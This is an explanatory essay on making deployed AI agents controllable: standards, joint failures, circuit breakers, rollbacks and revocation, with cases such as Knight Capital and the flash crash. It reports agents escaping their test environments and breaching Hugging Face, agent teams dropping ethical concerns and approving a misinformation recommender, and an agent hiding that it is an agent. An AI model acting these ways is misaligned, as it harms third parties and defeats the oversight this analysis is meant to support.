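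*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law, and accused the company of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. A shop has good reason to want to know which visitors are agents. Amazon also earns money from adverts on its shopping pages, which an agent may ignore.

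Comet needed no protocol or agreement with Amazon, because it used pages designed for people. If a retailer refuses to build a connection for agents, agents may therefore still use its site, but without credentials, proof of authority or shared logs. Reid and colleagues point out that even if a company provides separate entrances for people and agents, an agent can use the human one without disclosing that it is an agent. Tests meant to tell people from software are also becoming less reliable. A better response may be to make the agents' entrance faster and more useful, so that honest developers have a reason to choose it.

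### Whether standards create a new centre

Someone has to write common rules, and giving them that role could bring back central control in another form. If a standards body leaves out a way to withdraw an agent's authority, every company that uses the standard has the same gap. A credential issuer can shut an agent out of the market by refusing to renew its credential, and a large platform can do much the same by blocking it.

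The usual reply is that setting a rule once is very different from approving each action. Suppose 50 companies each run 80 agents, and each agent places ten orders a day. A central approval office would have to review 40,000 orders a day, and would need the local knowledge that Hayek thought no central board could gather. A standards body would only have to decide what an order message must contain, and the companies would still decide what to buy.

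How convincing this is depends on how much discretion the central body has. Let's Encrypt checks automatically whether an applicant controls a web address and doesn't judge what the website is for. But an issuer that gave agents credentials lasting one day, and renewed them only for agents it approved of, would in effect be deciding daily which agents could operate. Companies could reduce the issuer's power by accepting credentials from several issuers and requiring each to publish its grounds for refusal.

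A system designed to work without a central authority may still keep some central roles. In *AgentCity*, agents with different owners write their working rules as programs on a public blockchain, and software carries them out. People settle disputes and are responsible for their own agents. But the system's human founders write the basic rules, which no agent can change. The system also supplies special agents that register members and turn agreed rules into code. Ruan and Zhang leave how to elect these agents to future work.

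They do cite evidence for letting members write their own rules. In experiments by the political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues, people who shared a resource reached 37 per cent efficiency when they couldn't communicate, and 97 to 100 per cent when they could talk repeatedly and choose their own penalties. People also followed rules they had made themselves better than identical rules imposed on them. The participants were people rather than AI agents, but people would write a federation's rules too.

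Agents can also develop conventions without anyone being in charge. In AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, agents set up a public code repository where outside agents could contact them, and revised their conventions when those agents had difficulties. Reid and colleagues warn that such conventions may become hard to change once enough agents follow them. This would avoid giving a standards body too much power, but would also leave nobody to ask for a correction.

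### Standing rules for drones

The United States has been trying to replace individual approvals for drone operations with a common rule. Operators of small commercial drones normally have to keep them in sight. A company that wants to fly further, for example to deliver parcels or inspect power lines, needs a waiver or exemption from the FAA. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule called Part 108, under which operators that met set conditions could get a permit or certificate for a type of work instead of seeking a waiver or exemption. Other companies would run shared traffic services, through which operators would exchange planned routes and resolve conflicts before take-off. The FAA would still approve operators, flying areas and service providers, but it wouldn't have to clear each flight.

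A small version of this already exists. In July 2024, the FAA authorised two drone delivery companies, Zipline and Wing, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas using shared traffic services.

The proposed rule would also affect people who don't fly drones. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, explains that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would sometimes have to give way to drones, except near airports, in some controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a pilot who now flies legally without a transmitter could lose priority. A standard for AI agents could also put small suppliers at a disadvantage if large retailers dealt only with agents that carried a recognised credential.

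The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) describes a clash between the rule's promise and fears about safety.

On 3 December 2026, the rule was still not final. A White House office had been reviewing it since 10 July, and the legal deadline was 7 December. No operator has flown under the new rule, so nobody can yet compare its accidents or delays with those under waivers. Trials have not settled the safety questions either. An FAA trial programme that ended in 2025 identified further challenges. Its successor will study flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to *How New FAA Program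 Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026).

The case does show how slowly a common rule can arrive. Congress wanted a proposal by September 2024, which would have made the final rule due in January 2026. The FAA published the proposal 11 months late, and operators have had to keep applying for waivers. Companies that share a standard for AI agents could face similar delays when they change it, so they would do better to standardise how agents prove and lose their authority, and let each deployer choose its own limits. The retailer could then cut its order limit from £5,000 to £1,000 in an afternoon without asking the other members.

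## Why a system can fail when every agent keeps to its limits

Even if every deployer chooses sensible limits and every agent keeps to them, the agents can cause harm together. Hyland and colleagues express this as

P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G,

where each P is a guarantee about one agent and G is a guarantee about the whole system. In words, proving that every part is safe does not prove that the whole is safe. They want researchers to work out the conditions under which local guarantees survive when agents hand work to one another and combine their results. Without such proofs, they regard dividing a system into limited parts as a rule of thumb for engineers, not a guarantee of safety.

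An average failure rate can hide the danger of a shared flaw, such as one that might make all 40 copies of a purchasing agent misread a rule. This is true even if the flaw causes only some of the failures. Suppose 100 agents each fail on 1 per cent of days.

| Cause of the failures | Average failures a day | How often ten or more agents fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent fails independently | 1 | About once in 13 million days |
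| One shared flaw causes a tenth of each agent's failures | 1 | About once in 1,000 days |
| One shared flaw causes all the failures | 1 | Once in 100 days |

Thirteen million days is about 36,000 years. If a shared flaw causes only a tenth of the failures, that drops to less than three years, so a deployer can't ignore the flaw just because most failures have other causes.

### How separate agents come to fail together

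Two companies' agents can share a flaw without either company knowing, because both companies may have built on the same model or left the same default setting unchanged. Shared flaws also make agents worse at checking each other. Suppose one agent misreads 2 per cent of invoices, and a second agent that checks its work misses one in ten of those errors. If the misses are independent, 0.2 per cent of invoices go through wrong. If half the errors come from a blind spot that both agents share, the second agent misses all of that half, and 1.1 per cent go through wrong. For this reason, Hyland and colleagues recommend using different models, data or tools where one agent checks another's work.

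Errors can also build up along a chain of agents. If an order passes through ten agents and each handles 99 per cent of orders correctly, only about 90 per cent come out right. Later agents might catch some earlier mistakes, but they might also accept them. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected hardly any errors, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to better models giving more persuasive reasons, including for wrong answers.

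Agents can exhaust a shared resource even if each stays within its limit. If the retail group's warehouse holds 1,000 umbrellas and each of 40 shop agents may reserve up to 50, their limits add up to 2,000. If rain is forecast, the first 20 agents can reserve all the stock, and the other shops get none.

Feedback between agents can turn reasonable rules into an absurd result. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using software to price *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. Michael Eisen, a biologist, worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, while the other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the price reached about $23.7 million before anyone intervened. A local limit, such as a maximum price in either program, would have stopped the rise. In Germany's electricity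 grid, by contrast, engineers found a danger that a local limit had caused.

### The 50.2 hertz problem

Alternating current in Europe's grid runs at about 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. The frequency rises when power stations supply more than customers use and falls when they supply less. A solar installation has an inverter, which converts the panels' output into alternating current. German rules used to require the inverters in small installations to disconnect as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The rule made sense for a single installation, because a high frequency means that there is too much power or that part of the grid has separated from the rest.

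The rule dated from a time when Germany had little solar power. By the end of 2011 the country had about 25 gigawatts of solar capacity, much of it using the same threshold. The continental European grid held about 3 gigawatts in reserve, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, to cover a sudden loss of supply. If the frequency had reached 50.2 hertz on a sunny day, the inverters could have removed far more power than the reserve could replace. A small surplus would have become a large shortage, and automatic equipment might then have cut off customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

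This never happened, but the frequency had already passed the threshold on 4 November 2006, when the continental grid split into three and the frequency in the north-eastern part rose to about 51.4 hertz. It was about ten at night, so no solar panels were producing power.

In 2012, the German government ordered network operators to have the roughly 315,000 existing installations above 10 kilowatts adjusted, with deadlines running until the end of 2014. Some inverters got new thresholds spread between 50.3 and 51.5 hertz. If 13 gigawatts of solar power were divided equally among 13 thresholds, one at every tenth of a hertz in that range, crossing each threshold would remove only 1 gigawatt. The first few reductions might stop the frequency rising, and the other inverters would then stay connected.

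Newer inverters reduce their output gradually instead of switching off at 50.2 hertz. They cut it by 40 per cent for each hertz above that level, so at 50.7 hertz an inverter that was supplying 1,000 watts supplies 800.

Under the new rules, each inverter still acted on its own measurement, and no control room had to approve disconnections. But the engineers could only find the problem by adding up the installations, and only a body with authority over all the owners could require the change. A deployer can change software settings much faster than technicians can adjust inverters on hundreds of thousands of roofs, but only if it can reach every copy of the software.

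### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. A joint report published that September by the SEC and the CFTC, the federal regulators of shares and futures, begins with an investment fund that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's program was set to target sales equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

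High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of these contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon began selling the contracts, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

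The futures exchange then paused trading automatically for five seconds, and futures prices began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling because other automated traders had reached their own risk limits and stopped trading. Each was protecting itself, but together they left the market with very few buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share.

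People still disagree about the cause. The futures exchange argued that the fund's order was too small a part of the day's trading to explain the fall. Some trading also broke the rules. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on that day. But the economists Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the trading records and found that high-frequency traders had not changed their usual trading pattern as prices fell.

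### Circuit breakers and their side effects

The market already had circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading after a large fall, but the indexes had not fallen far enough to trigger them. From June 2010, exchanges also paused trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013, they began replacing this rule with price bands, under which shares in most large companies normally can't trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses. Regulators also tightened the market-wide rule, so a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 normally halts trading for 15 minutes and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day.

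The evidence on these rules is mixed. On 24 August 2015, the price bands caused almost 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Pauses in some shares made it harder for traders to value the funds that held them. In March 2020, the market-wide breaker halted trading on four days, and trading resumed each time without a repeat of 2010. That is encouraging, but nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts.

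China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, it introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to hurry as prices approached the limit. Economists call this a magnet effect. On 7 January, the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days. Like the 50.2 hertz rule, this safeguard gave everyone a reason to act at the same point. The American limits are further from ordinary daily movements and further apart, which may help explain why they have caused less trouble.

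### Comparing ways to organise AI agents

Researchers have begun to test how the connections between AI agents affect a group's results. In the broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran 260 combinations of model, structure and type of task. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In an independent group, agents worked separately and software joined their answers without comparing them. In a centrally coordinated group, one agent divided the work and checked the results. In a peer-to-peer group, agents debated each other, and a mixed group had a coordinator and some direct discussion. All the structures had the same total computing budget, so each agent in a group had less to work with than an agent working alone.

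The table gives the change in success rate compared with a single agent, for four of the six sets of tasks.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Centrally coordinated | Peer-to-peer | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
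| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

In financial research, one agent could read a company's official filings while another looked for news, and a coordinator could then combine their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, whereas a group spent much of its budget on messages about work that didn't need dividing. The most reliable statistical finding was that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, so as models improve, a single agent will be enough for more kinds of work.

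The study uses "error amplification" to estimate how much extra computing work comes from failures between agents. The figure was 17.2 for independent groups, 7.8 for peer-to-peer groups, 5.1 for mixed groups and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. This does not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent. Averaged over all six sets of tasks, independent groups failed on 63.0 per cent and single agents on 53.4 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. Centrally coordinated groups failed on 53.7 per cent and peer-to-peer groups on 52.3 per cent. These results support having agents check one another's work, but they give little reason to prefer a central agent to discussion among peers.

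Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web research only. Their formula had correctly predicted the best structure in 87 per cent of the cases they held back from the original data, but it wrongly predicted that the mixed structure would do best with all three new models. Independent groups did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but slightly better with both Gemini models.

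### Later results on hierarchy

Studies from 2026 disagree about the value of a coordinator. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared structures with up to 256 agents. In the most successful one, agents worked in a fixed order, saw what earlier agents had finished and chose their own roles. With three recent models, this structure scored 12 to 14 per cent higher than one in which a single agent assigned all the roles. In a smaller test with an older model, agents did worst when they all chose roles at the same time, without seeing one another's choices. An AI model graded the results, so the scores may partly reflect that model's biases.

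*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested one part of a hierarchy, the manager's power to order revisions. Teams of AI agents wrote two reports on each of 43 laptops, one under a manager who could order revisions and one under a manager who could only comment. The teams whose manager could order revisions used 51.5 per cent more tokens, the units of text that models process, and their reports were rated slightly less useful, at 4.62 out of 5 compared with 4.72. First drafts were about equally good in both teams. Revised reports contained more words such as "may" and "could", so the writing agent seems to have responded to criticism by becoming vaguer.

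*OrgAgent* (2026) found the opposite. Company-style hierarchies generally did better than flat groups, often at lower cost. The tasks may explain the difference. *OrgAgent* used reasoning questions, including reading comprehension tests, with definite answers that a manager can check. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority helps when it can verify the work and does harm when it can only offer opinions. This fits both results, although no experiment has compared the two kinds of task under the same conditions.

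A group may also cope better with failures if no agent has to wait for another. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents posted their findings to a shared store and used whatever was there. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4 per cent on a set of difficult research questions, and adding an eighth that returned only error messages made no difference. This was a mild test because the broken agent posted nothing. An agent that filled the store with false findings stated confidently might have misled the others.

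The central coordinator in these experiments is another AI agent that works during the task, so the results are weak evidence about an approval office staffed by people. The experiments also mainly measure how well a group completes its task, not whether people could redirect it. Dochkina came closest to testing this by including sudden changes of priorities among the shocks in her tests, but her resilience score doesn't measure how long a correction took or how many agents followed it. Researchers could measure how many agents follow a correction by changing an instruction halfway through a task, such as by banning a supplier, and counting the agents that still order from it.

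A group with a coordinator might do well on such a test, since people would have to instruct only one agent, but not if the coordinator misunderstood them. Hyland and colleagues warn that a coordinator with access to everything brings back the risks of a single all-powerful system, and suggest giving it a narrow job or having several coordinators check one another.

### A simulated market

Agents can also cause problems together when they have no common task. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University simulated a market in which customers' agents bought from agents representing restaurants or building contractors. When the search system showed the strongest models the three best matches, they came close to the best possible result for customers.

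Customers did worse when their agents had more choice. With 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the agents still contacted only a few businesses. They also accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and hardly ever chose the third. The businesses in this test differed only in speed, which gave the first to make an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most cases.

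No agent broke a rule by taking the first acceptable offer, but if every customer's agent does this, a business gains more from answering quickly than from improving its food or lowering its prices. The simulated businesses could not learn from experience, so the experiment did not show whether they would neglect quality. A marketplace might avoid the problem by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together, but Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

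### When a team behaves worse than its members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that good behaviour in one agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a group. The researchers gave the same twelve business problems to a single AI agent and to teams built on the same model. Ten were consultancy tasks, such as advising a bank that wanted higher profits, and drew on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The other two were software tasks.

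With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams met the business goals better than single agents did but departed further from the principles that Anthropic trains the model to follow. In a sample of 74 consultancy proposals, human raters gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and teams 0.38. Single agents' outright refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap across all the consultancy tasks.

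Dividing the work seems to have caused much of the problem. An agent assigned only a financial forecast tended not to consider who the plan would harm, while an agent working alone saw the whole plan. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored the concerns and left them out of later messages. In one software task, an agent wrote a fairly balanced news recommender, then approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, without pointing out the conflict. Adding more review did not close the gap between teams and single agents, and neither did changing from a hierarchy to a flat team.

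With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a task about treating hospital patients, but it stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two of OpenAI's models, although one of them also scored poorly as a single agent. So the retail group can't assume that its teams of agents will behave worse than single agents, but testing each agent separately can't rule this out.

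### Reducing the risk of joint failure

Using several different models makes it less likely that every agent fails at once, but it can make smaller joint failures more common. Suppose the 100 agents in the earlier example use four models, with 25 agents on each. Each model has a flaw that makes all its agents fail on 1 per cent of days, and the four flaws are unrelated.

| Agents failing on the same day | One design | Four designs |
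|---|---|---|
| At least 25 | Once in 100 days | About once in 25 days |
| At least 50 | Once in 100 days | About once in 1,700 days |
| All 100 | Once in 100 days | Once in 100 million days |

Variety leaves the average at one failure a day, so it helps most when harm rises steeply beyond some point, as it would have in the German grid once the loss of power exceeded the reserve. If 50 failures are twice as bad as 25, variety doesn't reduce the average harm.

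Models from different developers may also share more flaws than this calculation assumes. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested favoured the first offer, so mixing them would not have removed that bias. Mixing models can also lower performance. In an extra test by Kim and colleagues, centrally coordinated groups that combined models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below groups that used only the stronger model, while peer-to-peer groups did slightly better. A deployer also has to test four designs instead of one and may have to correct each separately.

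Staggering the agents' actions is usually easier. If all 40 purchasing agents retry a failed order after exactly one minute, they may overload the supplier's website again every minute. A random delay of up to ten minutes would spread the requests out, though some orders would be late. Agents can also respond gradually, as the newer inverters do. For example, they could order a few more umbrellas as the chance of rain rises instead of placing a large order when it passes 60 per cent.

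Neither method stops the total from becoming too large. To prevent that, someone has to be able to see the total and limit it. The retailer's warehouse software can count reservations and refuse any beyond the 1,000 umbrellas in stock. It doesn't have to approve each reservation below that number, so shops can still decide for themselves until stock runs short. Headquarters might also set aside a few umbrellas for each shop, so that the fastest agents can't take them all.

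Counting is harder when the agents belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. American shares trade on many exchanges, and regulators needed almost five months to publish their full account of the flash crash. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a combined record of orders and trades. Companies that run AI agents could send their figures to a shared service that publishes only the total, so that competitors don't learn one another's orders.

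A shared signal can sometimes let each agent detect the state of the whole system. Grid frequency, for example, lets every inverter detect a surplus without knowing what other rooftop panels are producing. But the signal has to measure the right thing. In 2010, the fund's program treated trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, when much of that volume was the same contracts being traded repeatedly.

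Deployers can look for such problems before launch by testing all the agents together, as Bansal and colleagues recommend. The retailer could run its 40 purchasing agents against simulated suppliers, then slow down one supplier's website or send every agent the same misleading price. It should record the largest total order and the worst day as well as the averages. It would need about 3,000 simulated days without a joint failure to be 95 per cent confident that one happens less than once in 1,000 days. This is practical in software, though simulated suppliers are a weaker test than the suppliers' real agents.

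## Stopping, revoking and correcting deployed agents

Tests before launch will miss some faults, so a deployer also needs a way to correct agents already in use. A person or program first has to detect the fault. Someone with enough authority then has to choose a response, unless a rule written in advance already sets one. The deployer sends out the change, waits for it to take effect, confirms that it reached every agent, and starts again with any it missed.

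### What a delay costs

As with the overpaid refunds, the damage grows until the correction takes effect:

faulty actions = agents × actions per hour × share that are faulty × delay in hours.

Suppose a company runs 2,000 agents, each taking 30 actions an hour, and a bad update makes 1 per cent of those actions faulty. If the correction takes 45 minutes, the agents take 450 faulty actions in that time. If it misses 5 per cent of the agents, those 100 agents take another 30 faulty actions every hour. After 15 hours they have doubled the total, so a small gap in coverage can matter as much as the original delay if nobody looks for it until the next day.

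The table divides the 45 minutes in a way that might be typical, although the figures are invented.

| Step | Minutes | Faulty actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 25 | 250 |
| Decide what to do | 15 | 150 |
| Send the change | 1 | 10 |
| Wait for it to take effect | 4 | 40 |

On these figures, sending the change instantly would prevent only ten faulty actions, while halving the time to detect the fault would prevent 125. But staff who look for faults by checking actions at random would have to check 240 an hour to find the first faulty one after 25 minutes on average, and they would have to recognise that it was faulty. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

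A cap on how fast agents act reduces the damage even if nobody notices a fault. A limit of ten actions an hour would cut the 450 faulty actions to 150, and the missed agents would then take ten an hour instead of 30. It would also prevent two-thirds of the agents' useful work. A limit of 40 would not restrict normal work or reduce the 450, but if a fault sent an agent into a loop of thousands of actions an hour, the limit would hold it to 40. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on each agent's action rate, tool use and total resource use, though they admit that choosing the thresholds is difficult.

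Detecting a fault is also of little use if nobody acts on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI later asked for its credentials to be revoked, and learned that they were already invalid and that its own agents were responsible for the attack. The organisation that grants access can therefore sometimes cut off an agent before its owner does.

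### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a software fault that its staff took about 45 minutes to stop, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight added code to the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old function was still on Knight's servers but no longer worked properly. It was supposed to count the shares it had traded and stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counting step elsewhere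 without retesting the function.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started the old function, which kept sending orders long after the customers' orders had been filled. The router made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

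Staff could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails with an error message that named the old function. But Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a very large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit did not block any orders or appear on the monitoring screen. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and flagged orders then started the old function there too.

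In the example of the 2,000 agents, a correction that misses some agents leaves those agents no worse off. Knight's incomplete update was worse than no update because it left an old program receiving orders written for a new one. Knight's attempt to reverse the update failed for a similar reason, as it restored the old program while orders still carried the new flag. A deployer that returns its agents to an earlier version therefore has to check that their instructions, tools and incoming messages still match that version.

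The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so Knight would have been justified in disconnecting the router long before anyone understood the fault. Someone needed the authority to do that and a rule for when to use it.

### Automatic limits without central approval

The Knight case also tested a rule that controls automated trading without requiring a regulator to approve each algorithm. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must be designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes. Each broker must control its own checks, with a few exceptions. It must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

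Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks, a practice known as "naked" access. The SEC calculated that a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. A limit that applies before each trade can stop this even if nobody has noticed the fault.

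The rule was fully in force by August 2012, but Knight's controls fell short of it. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. In its compliance review, Knight mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, did not state that Knight complied. A mistake with test data had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, but the company had responded mainly by fixing the system involved.

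Central approval of the new code probably would not have prevented the loss, because the code worked and the mistake was in how Knight installed it. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server. The $2 million limit could also have prevented most of the damage if it had blocked orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, and if these had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

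The case therefore supports the kind of limit the rule requires, but it also shows the weakness of letting each firm judge whether its own limits are good enough. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in October 2013, long after the trading losses, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. A regulator could look for inadequate limits earlier by testing brokers with a burst of dummy orders, without having to approve any algorithm. A company's headquarters could test its teams' agents in the same way.

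### Who has to be reachable

Every way of correcting an agent depends on someone or something being reachable at the right moment.

| Tool | Who or what must be reachable | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | The agent and any helpers it has started | They keep working |
| Revocation | Every system that accepts the agent's login | Some systems still accept it |
| Authority that expires | The service that renews it | Healthy agents stop as well |
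| Staged release | The staff who watch the first group of agents | The fault spreads to the rest |
| Rollback | The earlier version and every agent that has left it | Agents run a mixture of versions |
| Error budget | The team and someone who can halt its releases | The team keeps making risky changes |
| Shared incident report | A named contact at each organisation | Others have to find the fault themselves |

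A stop command can miss agents that nobody knows about. Reid and colleagues warn that when a company stops a lead agent, the helper agents which that agent started may keep running unnoticed. They recommend that shutting down the lead agent also send a stop signal to its helpers, and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

A company can also block actions instead of stopping agents. If the retail group's payment system rejects all orders from purchasing agents, even an agent missing from headquarters' list can't spend money through it. But blocking actions may leave work half done. For example, a customer-service agent could have promised a refund just before refunds were blocked, so staff would have to go through the unfinished cases.

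### Authority that runs out

Authority that expires can stop agents that a stop command fails to reach, because an agent loses its access unless its authority is renewed. If the 2,000 agents have logins that last four hours and expire at different times, the company can renew only the logins of agents that have the correction. The 100 missed agents would then lose access after two hours on average and would take about 60 more faulty actions in total before that.

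Shorter logins would reduce this further. If they lasted five minutes, the missed agents would take only one or two more faulty actions. But the company would have to process 576,000 renewals a day, and if the renewal service failed for more than five minutes, every agent would lose access. The right length depends on whether a faulty agent or an idle one does more harm.

Websites have used expiring digital certificates for decades. A site uses its certificate to prove that it controls its web address, and browsers warn users if the certificate has expired. The issuer can also revoke a certificate early, but many browsers load the page anyway if they can't check whether it has been revoked. Partly for this reason, browser makers and certificate issuers have agreed to shorten certificates' lifetimes. The maximum was 398 days until March 2026 and is now 200. It will fall to 100 days in March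 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Few site owners would renew so often by hand, but services such as Let's Encrypt have automated renewal.

Expiry can cause unintended outages on the web too. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain for most of a day. A deployer should therefore renew its agents' authority well before it expires and raise an alarm if a renewal fails.

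An agent with an expired login may still be running, just as a website can stay online after its certificate expires. Expiry works only if other systems check the date and refuse to deal with the agent.

### Releasing changes gradually

In a staged release, a deployer gives a change to a few agents, checks the results and then extends it to more. If the company in the example had first given its bad update to only 20 agents, it would have had four or five faulty actions in 45 minutes instead of 450.

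A small first group also gives staff fewer actions to check. At a fault rate of 1 per cent, they would need to check about 300 actions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fault. The 20 agents take that many in half an hour, so staff would have to check every action. They should also compare the results with those of agents on the old version, because it may have the same fault. A first group of 20 will not reveal problems that appear only when hundreds of agents draw on the same stock.

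Knight's staged release gave little protection because the exchange's programme had not yet started. The new code had no flagged orders to handle until 1 August, by which time it was already on seven servers. Each stage of a release has to last until the agents have used the part that changed.

Staged rollout can be too slow for urgent corrections. If a fix has to pass through three half-hour stages, agents still waiting for it can take several hundred more faulty actions. Rolling every agent back at once to a version that has already worked is usually safer, provided that everything the agents depend on is still compatible with that version.

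A rollback doesn't undo an agent's past actions. For trades between agents at different companies, Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period in which staff on either side can intervene before a deal becomes final. The retailer would need its suppliers to agree to this in advance, and they may want a higher price for goods they have to hold in the meantime.

An error budget is a rule, set in advance, for when a team must stop making changes. Google's engineers popularised the idea for online services. The organisation decides what share of failures it will accept over a period. The team may release changes freely until it has used up that share, and then only fixes until its results improve. This lets headquarters set one number for each team instead of reviewing every change.

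If the 2,000 agents work day and night, they take 43.2 million actions in a 30-day month, and a budget of 0.1 per cent allows 43,200 faulty ones. At 600 faulty actions an hour, the 45-minute fault would use only about 1 per cent of that budget, and the fault could run for three days before the budget ran out and the team had to act. Error budgets are therefore useful against a slow decline in quality but no substitute for an emergency stop. They also count a £5 refund error and a mistaken email to every customer equally unless someone weights them. And a team that counts its own errors has a reason to undercount them, as Wells Fargo's branches had a reason to make new accounts look active.

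### Learning from other organisations' failures

Companies that use the same model or tool can find a shared fault faster if they tell each other what they notice. Suppose ten companies have the same hidden fault, and each would take ten days on average to notice it, with the same chance of noticing it every day. The first company will notice it after about one day on average. If it tells the others at once, they can correct the fault about nine days sooner than they would alone.

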